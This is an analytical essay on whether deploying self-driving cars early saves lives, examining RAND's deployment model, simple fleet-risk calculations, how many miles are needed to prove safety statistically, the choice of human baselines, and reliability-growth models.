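Models calculate whether early deployment saves lives overall from assumptions about how dangerous the system is at launch, how fast it improves, how widely people use it and what would have happened otherwise. The main result of the best-known model, by Kalra and Groves at RAND, is that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths in the United States.

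### How RAND's model works

Kalra and Groves's model first calculates road deaths in a future without automated cars. The user chooses how fast travel will grow and how much safer ordinary cars will become, and the model multiplies each year's miles by the deaths per mile. The user then adds automated cars by choosing when they arrive, how quickly they spread, how much extra travel they encourage, how safe they are at first and how safe they become. The model also accounts for software upgrades, which can make an older automated car as safe as the newest ones; without them, a car stays as safe as it was when sold. The difference in deaths between the two futures is the number of lives saved or lost.

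Suppose Americans drive three trillion miles a year and one person dies for every 100 million miles, or 30,000 people a year. Automated cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 300 lives a year if they took over 10% of the travel. Cars that are 90% safer would save 21,600 if they took over 80% of it, but only 270 if they took over 1%. If the owners of cars that are 10% safer travel 10% further, the extra travel cancels almost all of the benefit, because deaths fall by only 1% (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

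RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), an online version of the model, describes the forces behind these inputs as deeply uncertain. Kalra and Groves therefore simulated 500 futures with different trends for automated and ordinary cars. They compared a policy of admitting automated cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in every combination tested. Their full report, *The Enemy of Good*, estimates that waiting would lead to more than half a million additional deaths in some cases. At best, waiting led to about as many deaths as early use, which happened when the cars improved rapidly without widespread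 deployment. Kalra and Groves considered that implausible.

The fact that the result holds in every future is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the result follows from the starting point. A car that is 10% safer than human drivers saves lives from its first mile. Waiting gives up those lives, and can make up for them only if the later cars spread much faster or turn out much better. The 500 futures show that nothing within the ranges Kalra and Groves chose reverses the result, but they aren't a sample of what is likely to happen. The ranges also don't include cars that are more dangerous than human drivers at launch.

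In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini makes a similar point about the predicted future. He describes RAND as advocating rapid adoption to reach a "posited" future sooner, and says this raises questions about how anyone predicts such futures and about the ethics of transferring risk between future and current users.

### The two published scenarios

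RAND illustrates the model with two of these futures. In one, consumers can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. Many people hesitate, and the cars take 40 years to account for 80% of the miles Americans travel. The cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer than today's drivers) by 2035, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. Buyers trust them more, so the cars account for 80% of miles within 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

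In this comparison, introducing the cars early could help by making them improve faster or by letting people switch to them sooner. RAND emphasises the faster improvement, but this can account for only a little of the benefit. Early use makes the cars nearly perfect in 2035 instead of 2040, and most travel is still in ordinary cars during those five years.

Those five years contribute little in a rough reconstruction, which assumes that safety and the automated share of travel both rise in a straight line and that the share stays at 80% once it gets there. If about 52,000 people would die each year without automation, the early scenario saves 1.1 million lives and the late scenario saves about 566,000, close to RAND's 580,000. If the cars still arrive in 2020 but take until 2040 to become nearly perfect, the early scenario saves only about 24,000 fewer lives. Faster learning therefore explains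 around 5% of the gap between the scenarios, and earlier adoption explains the rest.

Learning from use could still be very important. If the cars could not become nearly perfect without wide use, the late scenario would never happen. But Kalra and Groves chose both dates, so the published totals are not evidence of how much wide use speeds up improvement.

Events have followed neither scenario. The New Republic reports that Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in the United States in 2026. Waymo already reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers would have had, which puts its cars between the 75% and 90% thresholds on that measure. Waymo reached that level without widespread deployment, but slowly, since the project began at Google in 2009.

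Kalra thought the right threshold for regulators to admit the cars was probably somewhere between just better than the average driver and nearly perfect. In RAND's account, she repeats her warning about a backlash, adding that even a relatively safe car could provoke one and that the result might be the greatest loss of life of all. The model has no input for a backlash, though a user could imitate one by making the cars spread more slowly.

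RAND also discloses that while Kalra worked on the research, her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an automated vehicle company, and that he had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND says that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which was peer reviewed. The connection is a good reason to look at the inputs, and RAND has made that easy by letting anyone change them.

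A more recent forecast, of traffic injuries, was published in JAMA Surgery in December 2025. Howe interviews its lead author, Armaan Malhotra, in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?* According to Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*, the cars could prevent 67,000 American injuries by 2035 if they accounted for 1% of travel and halved the risk, or more than a million if they accounted for 10% and cut it by 80%. The higher figure is about 16 times the lower one because it assumes ten times the travel and 1.6 times the reduction in risk. Like RAND's scenarios, the forecast multiplies assumptions about adoption by assumptions about safety, and it starts with cars that are already safer than human drivers.

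### A fleet that starts out more dangerous

A much simpler model can deal with cars that start out worse. Suppose a fleet drives the same distance every year, and that human drivers would cause 100 deaths over that distance. The fleet's relative risk is 1.5 at launch and falls by 20% a year, so after *t* years it is

*R* = 1.5 × 0.8^*t*

At launch the fleet's death rate is 50 a year higher than that of human drivers, and after twelve months it is 20 a year higher. Over the first *T* years the fleet causes 150 × (1 − 0.8^*T*) ÷ 0.223 deaths, where 0.223 is the natural logarithm of 1 ÷ 0.8, and human drivers would have caused 100 × *T*. Relative risk falls to 1 after 1.8 years. By then the fleet has caused 224 deaths and human drivers would have caused 182, so the initial excess harm is 42 deaths. The two totals are equal after 3.9 years, which is the break-even point.

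If risk falls by only 10% a year, the fleet reaches parity after 3.8 years and 90 extra deaths, and breaks even after 8.3 years. Halving the rate of improvement roughly doubles all three figures, because the fleet spends about twice as long at each level of risk.

If relative risk falls by 20% a year but levels off at 1.1, the fleet never breaks even. It has caused about 126 extra deaths after ten years and causes ten more each year after that. For the first 16 months it is exactly as dangerous as the fleet that keeps improving, so a regulator could not tell from its crash record over that time that it would stop improving.

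### Waiting for parity instead

Breaking even after 3.9 years is not enough to justify early release if the developer could instead keep this fleet in supervised testing until it is as safe as human drivers. This comparison of the two policies assumes that the system improves by 20% a year whenever it is in use, that humans do all the driving until its release, and that testing causes no deaths.

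| Policy | Years to parity | Deaths avoided in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1.8 | 400 |
| Test first, improving 10% a year | 3.8 | 281 |
| Test first, improving 16% a year | 2.3 | 400 |
| Test first, improving 20% a year | 1.8 | 442 |

When testing improves the system as fast as use does, waiting avoids 42 more deaths than deploying now. These are again the initial excess harm, the extra deaths that the fleet deployed now causes before parity, since the two fleets are identical from then on. When testing improves the system half as fast, waiting takes two years longer to reach parity and avoids 119 fewer deaths than deploying now. The two policies avoid the same number of deaths when testing takes about six months longer than use to reach parity.

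In this example, early deployment saves lives only if it speeds up learning, compared with testing, by enough to offset the initial excess harm. Even good data showing that the system improves in use would not establish this, because the system might have improved just as much in testing.

How far early deployment has to bring parity forward depends on how safe the mature system is. If relative risk stopped falling at 0.5, each year of delay would eventually lead to only 50 more deaths, and early deployment would have to bring parity forward by about ten months instead of six.

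Public reaction matters too. If a crash led regulators to suspend the early fleet for a year and a half, and the system didn't improve during that time, early deployment would lose its whole advantage over slower testing.

Supervised testing carries some risk, so treating it as harmless is a simplification. Templeton writes in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* that supervised testing generally appears very safe when developers do it properly, but has failed when they don't. Any deaths it causes must be subtracted from the lives saved by waiting. If learning is equally fast, testing would have to cause 42 deaths to lose its advantage, which is hard to imagine for a small fleet with a trained driver in every car.

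### When early cars also spread sooner

The fleet in the example is at full size from its first day, but real fleets start small, which helps the case for early deployment. If the fleet drove a tenth as far until it reached parity and still improved by 20% a year, it would cause about four extra deaths instead of 42.

The effect is much larger over RAND's timescale. In the reconstruction of its early scenario, if the cars arrive in 2020 with a relative risk of 1.5 instead of 0.9 and still become nearly perfect in 2035, they reach parity with human drivers in 2025, after about 2,500 extra deaths. By 2070 they have saved nearly 1.08 million lives, only about 24,000 fewer than if they had been 10% safer than human drivers from the start.

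If developers instead test the cars until 2025 and improve them just as fast, nobody dies in the early phase, but the cars start to spread five years later and have saved about 160,000 fewer lives by 2070. On these assumptions, it is better to launch cars that are worse than human drivers even if developers learn nothing from their use.

That result depends on the assumption that the cars take 40 years after going on sale to reach 80% of travel, however safe they are. But in RAND's late scenario, the safer cars take only 30 years. If cars launched at parity in 2025 also took 30 years, waiting would save about 20,000 more lives than launching in 2020.

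Cars that only match human drivers would probably spread more slowly than nearly perfect ones. But cars 50% more dangerous than human drivers would probably also spread more slowly than RAND expected safer cars to, especially after a few widely reported deaths. Launching early could easily slow adoption instead of speeding it up.

### Learning by doing and learning in the laboratory

Economists have studied whether to learn about a technology by using it or before using it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models a regulator who decides, in each of two periods, how widely people may use an AI system that might be harmful. Under what he calls learning by doing, wider use of a harmful system in the first period makes the regulator more likely to discover the harm. Under lab learning, the chance of discovering it is the same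 however widely the system is used.

Suppose that full use of a system brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful system also does damage of 3, and that the system has a 40% chance of being harmful. The expected value of using it in the first period is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a regulator who could learn nothing from its use would refuse. But full use reveals whether the system is harmful. If it is, the regulator withdraws it. There is a 60% chance that it is not, in which case people keep using it and gain another 1 in the second period. If the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, this possible gain adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so deployment has an expected value of 0.34 despite the expected loss in the first period.

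Full use is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below (1 + *δ*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *δb*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* is the damage and *δ* is the discount factor. Here, that threshold is 49%. Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but a plus sign follows from his own expression for the payoff.

If a laboratory is certain to expose a harmful system, the regulator can wait one period and gain the 0.54 without the early loss. Early use is worse by the amount of that loss, just as it was worse by 42 deaths when the developer learned as much from testing as from use. A less reliable laboratory would also justify waiting, provided it caught a harmful system at least 72% of the time.

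If use were irreversible and the chance of harm were 40%, it would be best not to deploy the system at all. If the chance were 35%, it would be best to give the system to slightly under half of potential users, to learn something without committing everyone.

Gans's model covers only part of the argument for early deployment. In it, the technology never gets safer, and use only reveals whether it was harmful all along. The regulator also adds up the gains and losses of both periods without regard to who bears them, so the model does not address the objection that early deployment puts the expected loss on the first users while later users get the benefit.

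Acemoglu and Lensman reach more cautious conclusions in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They assume that society learns about the risks over time, and find that adoption should be gradual at first and then speed up. As Gans points out, the case for delay depends on being able to learn about the risks without using the technology. He thinks laboratory results carry over well when the process being studied works the same way outside the laboratory, and less well when a system changes how people behave. A developer can test on a closed track whether a car's sensors detect a pedestrian, but not whether pedestrians will start stepping out in front of cars that always stop. Supervised testing falls in between, because the traffic is real but a human may take over before a mistake has consequences.

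Deploying a system might also make it safer by giving its developer a reason to spend money on safety. *Smart products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2019) models a company that decides how much to invest in the safety of an automated car and when to start selling it. The model uses American insurance claims to set the accident rate of ordinary cars at 0.074 a year. Without regulation or extra liability, the company launches its car when the car's accident rate is 0.118, about 1.6 times the rate of ordinary cars. When the model adds a safety standard for new cars, welfare is highest if the standard limits their accident rate to about 0.085, or 1.15 times the rate of ordinary cars.

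Dawid and Muehlheusser's model is one of the few in which the best policy is to allow cars slightly worse than human drivers. One reason is that they measure welfare in money and count buyers' enjoyment of the cars and the company's profits alongside the cost of accidents, so a passenger's free time can make up for somebody else's injury. They also assume how far each unit of investment lowers the accident rate, and choose the numbers to give a plausible launch date.

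In the model, a stricter safety standard delays the launch but speeds up investment, because the company can't sell any cars until it meets the limit. A few years later, the cars are safer than they would have been with an earlier launch. A rule against worse-than-human cars could therefore make testing more productive, and a developer may be able to improve faster under such a rule than its current progress in testing suggests. Making the company pay for more of the damage also delays the launch, but it slows investment in the early years.

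Automated cars could also bring more benefits simply because there are more of them. Luo, Saigal and colleagues model automated cars that make traffic less efficient until there are enough of them on the road, and look for the subsidies that would best shorten this period. Dawid and Muehlheusser suggest that safety could also improve with the number of automated cars if they communicated with one another. Early deployment could then lower the accident rate without any learning from experience, but only if the danger came from having too few automated cars rather than from faults in their driving.

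*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in AI development that gives safety researchers time to catch up. The value of the pause is the future hazard that their work removes, minus the hazard people face during it. If research is equally productive at every stage and early findings remain useful, it is best to do the research early. Waiting is better only if more powerful models make the research more productive and early findings would have faded. A defender of early driverless use similarly needs to argue that developers learn considerably more from a mile with nobody at the wheel than from a supervised one, or that the lessons of testing don't last.

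The number of miles driven is not enough to show how much developers learn, because they learn much more from some miles than from others. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) compares random deployment with a method that chooses which group of routes to drive next. The method took less than a fifth of the time that random deployment did, estimated the cars' risk more accurately and exposed people to less danger. The method measures the cars' risk but does not reduce it. Still, a developer who can find a car's weaknesses that much faster in testing has less need to look for them with a large driverless fleet.

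## How much driving it takes to prove a level of safety

Every model of early deployment needs an estimate of the system's risk relative to a human driver's, and for deaths this is very hard to measure. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every person killed on the roads, so a self-driving car could be several times as dangerous as a human driver and still go millions of miles without killing anyone. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show how safe it is.

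### A fleet with no deaths

The simplest case is a fleet that hasn't killed anybody. Suppose its true death rate is *r* per mile and every mile carries the same small risk, whatever happened on the others. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). Once *n* is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%, a fleet as dangerous as *r* would probably have killed someone by then. For a confidence level *C*, the distance is

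*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet with no deaths has to drive about three times the distance that human drivers average per death, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which barely changes the distance. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million, but that distance is enough only if the fleet has had no deaths.

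*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the 95% means a fleet above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of driving so far without a death. It doesn't mean that the fleet is 95% likely to be safe, because that likelihood also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

Safe fleets would also often fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would fail 95% of the time, one half as dangerous would fail 78% of the time, and even one 90% safer would have a one-in-four chance of failing.

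A developer whose fleet kills someone during the test can't just keep driving until the figures improve. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for automated driving, uses the same formula to decide when a test can stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that extending the test afterwards makes a false pass more likely. A developer who allows for one death from the start needs about 435 million miles. If the developer plans for no deaths but has one, and then extends the test to 435 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

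### A fleet that is somewhat safer

Real fleets will cause some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet that is truly 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive before its record showed that it was safer at all. If *h* is the human death rate and *λ* is the fleet's, the distance is

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + *z*) ÷ (*h* − *λ*))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level, and *z* depends on how likely the test should be to recognise the safer fleet. For a 50% chance, *z* is 0 and the fleet needs 5 billion miles. For an 80% chance, *z* is 0.842 and it needs 11 billion. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so small improvements are far harder to detect. A fleet that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

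Kalra and Paddock's results for less serious harm are much more manageable:

| Miles needed at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate at this level to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
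| To show that a fleet 20% safer is safer (four-in-five chance) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large improvements also take fewer miles to prove. By an exact calculation, a fleet that was 80% safer than human drivers would have a better than four-in-five chance of being shown to be safer within about 580 million miles, even if it killed one or two people over that distance.

### Inferring deaths from lesser harm

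The distances are about 70 times shorter for injuries than for deaths because human drivers injure about 70 people for each one they kill. But a fleet that reduces injuries reduces deaths by the same proportion only if its crashes are as severe as those of human drivers. If it cuts injuries by 80% but each injury is five times as likely to be fatal, the number of deaths stays the same.

The mix does differ in practice. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, nearly half of its cars' injury crashes were rear-end collisions, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both differences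 probably make Waymo's crashes less deadly than human drivers', which would fit its larger reduction in serious injuries. But another company's car might be excellent in slow traffic and occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at 45 miles an hour, in which case its injury record would make it look safer than it was.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, which covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, examined types of crash common enough to test statistically over that distance. The most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. Human drivers have about 0.23 such crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities, roughly 20 times the national death rate, so a fall in that category could come almost entirely from fewer serious injuries.

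The formulas also assume that deaths occur independently, although one defective software update could cause many at once. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and its ordinary crashes kill 0.2 people a year, far fewer than human drivers would. Suppose also that a bad update kills 20 people once a decade on average. The long-run death rate is then 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. Yet the fleet has a 44% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death and so passing a test that is supposed to pass at most 5% of fleets more dangerous than human drivers.

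### Which human drivers to compare with

Koopman and Widen describe a new car with the latest safety equipment, driving in fair weather on empty city streets. The national average it has to beat includes 12-year-old cars, snow, twilight, dangerous secondary roads and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. If a developer ran its cars where human drivers were unusually safe and compared them with a human rate 2.5 times the true rate there, a relative risk of 2 would appear to be 0.8.

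Waymo's researchers have done a good deal to avoid this. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) calculate human crash rates separately by place, type of road and type of vehicle. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a robotaxi service in San Francisco to show that even a city-wide rate can mislead. During early testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved into busier areas, where the human crash rate was more than 30% above the average. A fixed benchmark would have made the cars look too safe at first and too dangerous later. Waymo now adjusts for location, but not for time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

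Some other comparisons make self-driving cars look more dangerous than they are. Waymo gives the example of two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A self-driving car that also crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but comparing it with the number of crashes per mile would make it look twice as dangerous. The same mistake can affect comparisons of deaths, since a fatal crash often involves more than one vehicle.

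Figures for human drivers are least complete for minor crashes, where the fleets have plenty of data, because police never hear about many of these crashes. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries go unreported, whereas the company has to report even a scratch. Records of human drivers' fatal crashes are much more complete, but the fleets have the least data on deaths.

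It is also debatable whether the human baseline should include people who shouldn't be driving. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, observes that a car as safe as the average driver is "somewhere between drunk and sober". Goodall estimated how often a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver would crash, using a study that recorded more than 3,500 people as they drove. Such driving made up 18.7% of the total but 12.3% of the crashes, so its crash rate was about a third lower than the average. If the same were true of deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 410 million miles without one to show that it was as safe as these drivers, instead of the 275 million needed to show that it was as safe as the average driver.

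Nearly all of that reduction came from attention and caution. Excluding drunk drivers lowered the crash rate by only half a percent, but most of the crashes were minor. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, according to federal figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, so excluding drunk drivers would probably lower the rate of fatal crashes much more.

Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers because it wants to measure their effect on current road safety, and because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. That is the right comparison for estimating lives saved or lost, provided the cars replace a typical mix of drivers. It is less convincing as a standard for what a company may put on the road, since a taxi firm couldn't justify employing a dangerous driver by pointing out that the average includes drunk drivers.

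Any baseline also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and from 1.19 in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. A fleet with a constant rate of 1.15 deaths per 100 million miles would have been safer than human drivers in 2024 and more dangerous than them in 2025.

### Better brakes and a worse driver

A new car's safety equipment can make its computer driver look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of human drivers in similar conditions. In their example, the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which all the automated cars have and many older cars lack. The automated cars would be safer still with a person driving.

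Suppose human drivers in ordinary cars cause 100 deaths over some distance, and would cause 80 if all their cars had automatic braking. A computer driving cars with automatic braking causes 90 over the same distance. The computer's relative risk is 0.9 compared with existing traffic but 1.125 compared with a person driving the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the deaths that automatic braking prevents offset the deaths that the computer adds.

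Their example is hypothetical, but they cite Goodall's later analysis of an automation feature that a human driver had to supervise. Early users crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than with it off, though still much less often than the average American driver.

The cars in the example save ten lives, and a utilitarian choosing between them and existing traffic would choose the cars. But putting the same brakes in cars with human drivers would save 20 lives. A developer of such cars could also meet the requirement of a positive risk balance from the first day without building a computer that drives as well as a person.

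### Deciding without proof

Nobody can establish a new self-driving car's death rate by test-driving it before wide use, so every decision to deploy one is made under uncertainty. Kalra and Paddock doubt that simulation and other methods will remove that uncertainty. They recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

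One response is to treat the difficulty of proof as a reason to proceed. Demanding proof can itself do harm, because a test can fail to recognise a safer car and leave people relying on human drivers for longer. Requiring 11 billion miles before release would amount to a ban. Kalra and Paddock mention that regulators could instead accept cars shown to be no more than slightly worse than human drivers. If the regulator tolerated a death rate up to 20% higher, a fleet that was actually 20% safer would need a little under 3 billion miles to show that it met this standard. That is a quarter of the distance, but still far too much for a test programme.

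A pilot can at least reveal that a car is very dangerous. If a fleet were five times as dangerous as human drivers, there would be roughly a four-in-five chance that it caused too many deaths in its first 100 million miles to blame on bad luck. It would have caused about four extra deaths by then. If the fleet were only 20% more dangerous, Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that it would have to drive about 17 billion miles, causing about 37 extra deaths, for the same chance of detection. Death counts are therefore unlikely to reveal a small difference soon enough for a regulator who plans to stop a deployment if the cars prove more dangerous than human drivers.

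Koopman and Widen conclude instead that developers should offer other kinds of proof. Other industries whose products can kill people rely on agreed safety standards, but American regulators have never required carmakers to follow the car industry's own standards. These standards require developers to find and deal with hazards, including faults that could affect every car at once, but let them choose the technology. Before release, Waymo already relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses crash statistics as a check after release.

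This seems the better response. An engineer who follows a good standard may find a missing safeguard before it kills anyone, but compliance can't show whether a car's relative risk is 0.8 or 1.2. Determining that requires driving data as well as engineering evidence.

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to do so. Suppose that, before any road testing, engineers are 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. To be cautious, Zhao and colleagues assign the remaining 10% to the possibility that the car is barely worse than human drivers. The safer car would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, while the barely worse one would have a 47% chance of doing so. If nobody dies over that distance, which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's, the engineers' confidence rises to about 95%. If they start out only 10% confident, they need 476 million miles to reach 95%.

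It is hard to be 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer before it has driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues think the confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can check thoroughly, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Software updates reduce that confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a new version whose predecessor drove 69 million miles without a death. If the new version is certain to be at least as safe, it needs no further driving, but if that is only 99% certain, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. A developer who believes that its car is still more dangerous than human drivers does not have this initial confidence in the car's safety.

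## How to test a forecast of improvement before deployment

Proving that a fleet of autonomous cars has become safer takes even more driving than proving that it is safer than human drivers. The human death rate is based on tens of thousands of deaths a year, so it hardly varies by chance, and a developer can compare the fleet's record against it. To measure improvement, the developer has to compare two of the fleet's own records, both of which are affected by chance.

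Suppose a fleet drives the same distance in two periods, and its true rate of harm falls by a proportion *d* between them. The number of harmful events it needs in the first period is about

*E* = (1.96 + *z*)² × (2 − *d*) ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence in a two-sided test, which can detect a rise or a fall, and *z* is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a 20% fall, *E* is 354. At the human death rate, 354 deaths take about 32 billion miles, and the second period requires the same distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take only 11 billion miles to show that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers was safer at all. Their test was one-sided, but a one-sided test for a trend would still need about 26 billion miles in each period.

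More frequent events and larger improvements bring the distance down:

| Miles needed in each period | Human rate per 100 million miles | To detect a 20% fall | To detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 32 billion | 4.4 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 460 million | 62 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 186 million | 25 million |

These distances are for a fleet that starts out as dangerous as human drivers. A fleet that is twice as dangerous needs half as many miles. One that injures 82% fewer people than human drivers needs more than 2.5 billion miles to show a further 20% fall in injuries. Evidence therefore accumulates fastest when the cars are doing the most harm. Whatever the distance, a fleet will have injured about 354 people in the first period and 283 in the second by the time it proves a 20% fall.

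Real records also vary more from month to month than chance would explain, perhaps because a fleet moves into a harder district or the weather turns. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed 479 *disengagements*, in which a car under test leaves self-driving mode and its human driver takes over. Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox had reported them to California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile fell by about 2% a month, which looks like weak evidence of improvement, but its monthly figures had twice the variance that the simplest model allows. Once Pan and colleagues accounted for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. Their estimate allows for anything from a 47% fall per year to a 13% rise. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement, and Zoox showed none. With as much scatter as Waymo's, the number of events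 needed to detect a 20% fall rises from 354 to about 720.

### Fitting a curve to past failures

Engineers can make better use of a record by fitting a curve to all of it instead of comparing two halves. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed a regularity in machines that his company was testing and repairing. When he plotted the average failure rate so far against the hours of operation, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell along a straight line. Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned this into what engineers call the Crow-AMSAA model. The expected number of failures by time or distance *t* is

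*N*(*t*) = *λt*^*β*

and the failure rate at that point is *λβt*^(*β* − 1). If *β* is 1, the rate is constant. Below 1 it falls, and above 1 it rises.

Suppose a pilot fleet has 20 crashes in its first million miles and 100 in its first ten million. With *t* in millions of miles, *λ* is 20 and *β* is about 0.70. The fleet has averaged ten crashes per million miles, but its current rate is seven. If human drivers on the same streets have four crashes per million miles, the curve predicts that the fleet will match their rate at 64 million miles. By then it would have had 110 more crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It would break even on total crashes at 210 million miles.

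Those forecasts are less exact than they look. With 100 crashes, the 95% range for *β* runs from about 0.56 to 0.84, which puts the parity point anywhere between 22 million and 900 million miles. The forecast of 62 crashes over the next ten million miles is much more precise, with a likely range of roughly 40 to 90. A growth curve can support a decision about the next few months, but it is a poor basis for promising when a fleet will have made up for its early harm.

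The curve also depends on the assumption that each hidden fault causes failures at its own rate, that engineers fix a fault after it causes a failure, and that the remaining faults cause fewer failures. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) adapts the power law to self-driving cars and adds simulated test miles to real ones, which makes sense only if a simulated mile exposes as many faults as a real one.

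Zhao and colleagues tested eight growth models, including Duane's, on 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's road testing. They predicted the distance to each disengagement using only the earlier ones, then compared each prediction with the actual distance. If a model is well calibrated, about half the actual distances should be shorter than its predicted medians. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After Zhao and colleagues corrected each model for its past errors, most predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Another check, described in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), is to fit a flexible curve alongside the standard formula. A large gap between them means the formula does not suit the data.

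None of these checks covers the most important forecast, the one for the newest software. If an update made the car far more dangerous, the model would still give the same forecast until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend growth models for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

A change of routes or weather can also make the model's forecasts wrong, just as it distorts comparisons with human drivers. New kinds of failure are the hardest to allow for. No curve fitted to earlier crashes would have predicted either of two events that Koopman and Widen describe. In one, a robotaxi followed the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half, and drove into it. In the other, a group of cars stopped in the street when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile network.

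### Earning a little more exposure

Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, uses new airliners to show how a small chance that a system is unsafe can account for most of its risk. In the example, 90% of newly certified models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident on each flight, but the other 10% have a one-in-100 chance. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 on each flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is among the unsafe 10%.

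Each safe flight makes it less likely that the model is a bad one. After 500 safe flights, the passenger's risk is about one in 135,000, because a model that bad would almost certainly have had an accident by then. If bad models instead had an accident only once in 1,000 flights, most of them would complete 500 flights without one, and the passenger's remaining risk would be about one in 16,000. The remaining risk is higher in this second case, even though the fault is less dangerous, because 500 flights are less likely to reveal it.

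Bayesian inference updates probabilities using evidence. It normally requires a starting probability for every possible accident rate, and nobody can justify so many numbers for a new car. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, engineers supply only the few probabilities they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its safety target, and make the worst-case assumption about everything else. Zhao and colleagues used this method to calculate how many miles a car would have to drive without a death to establish its safety.

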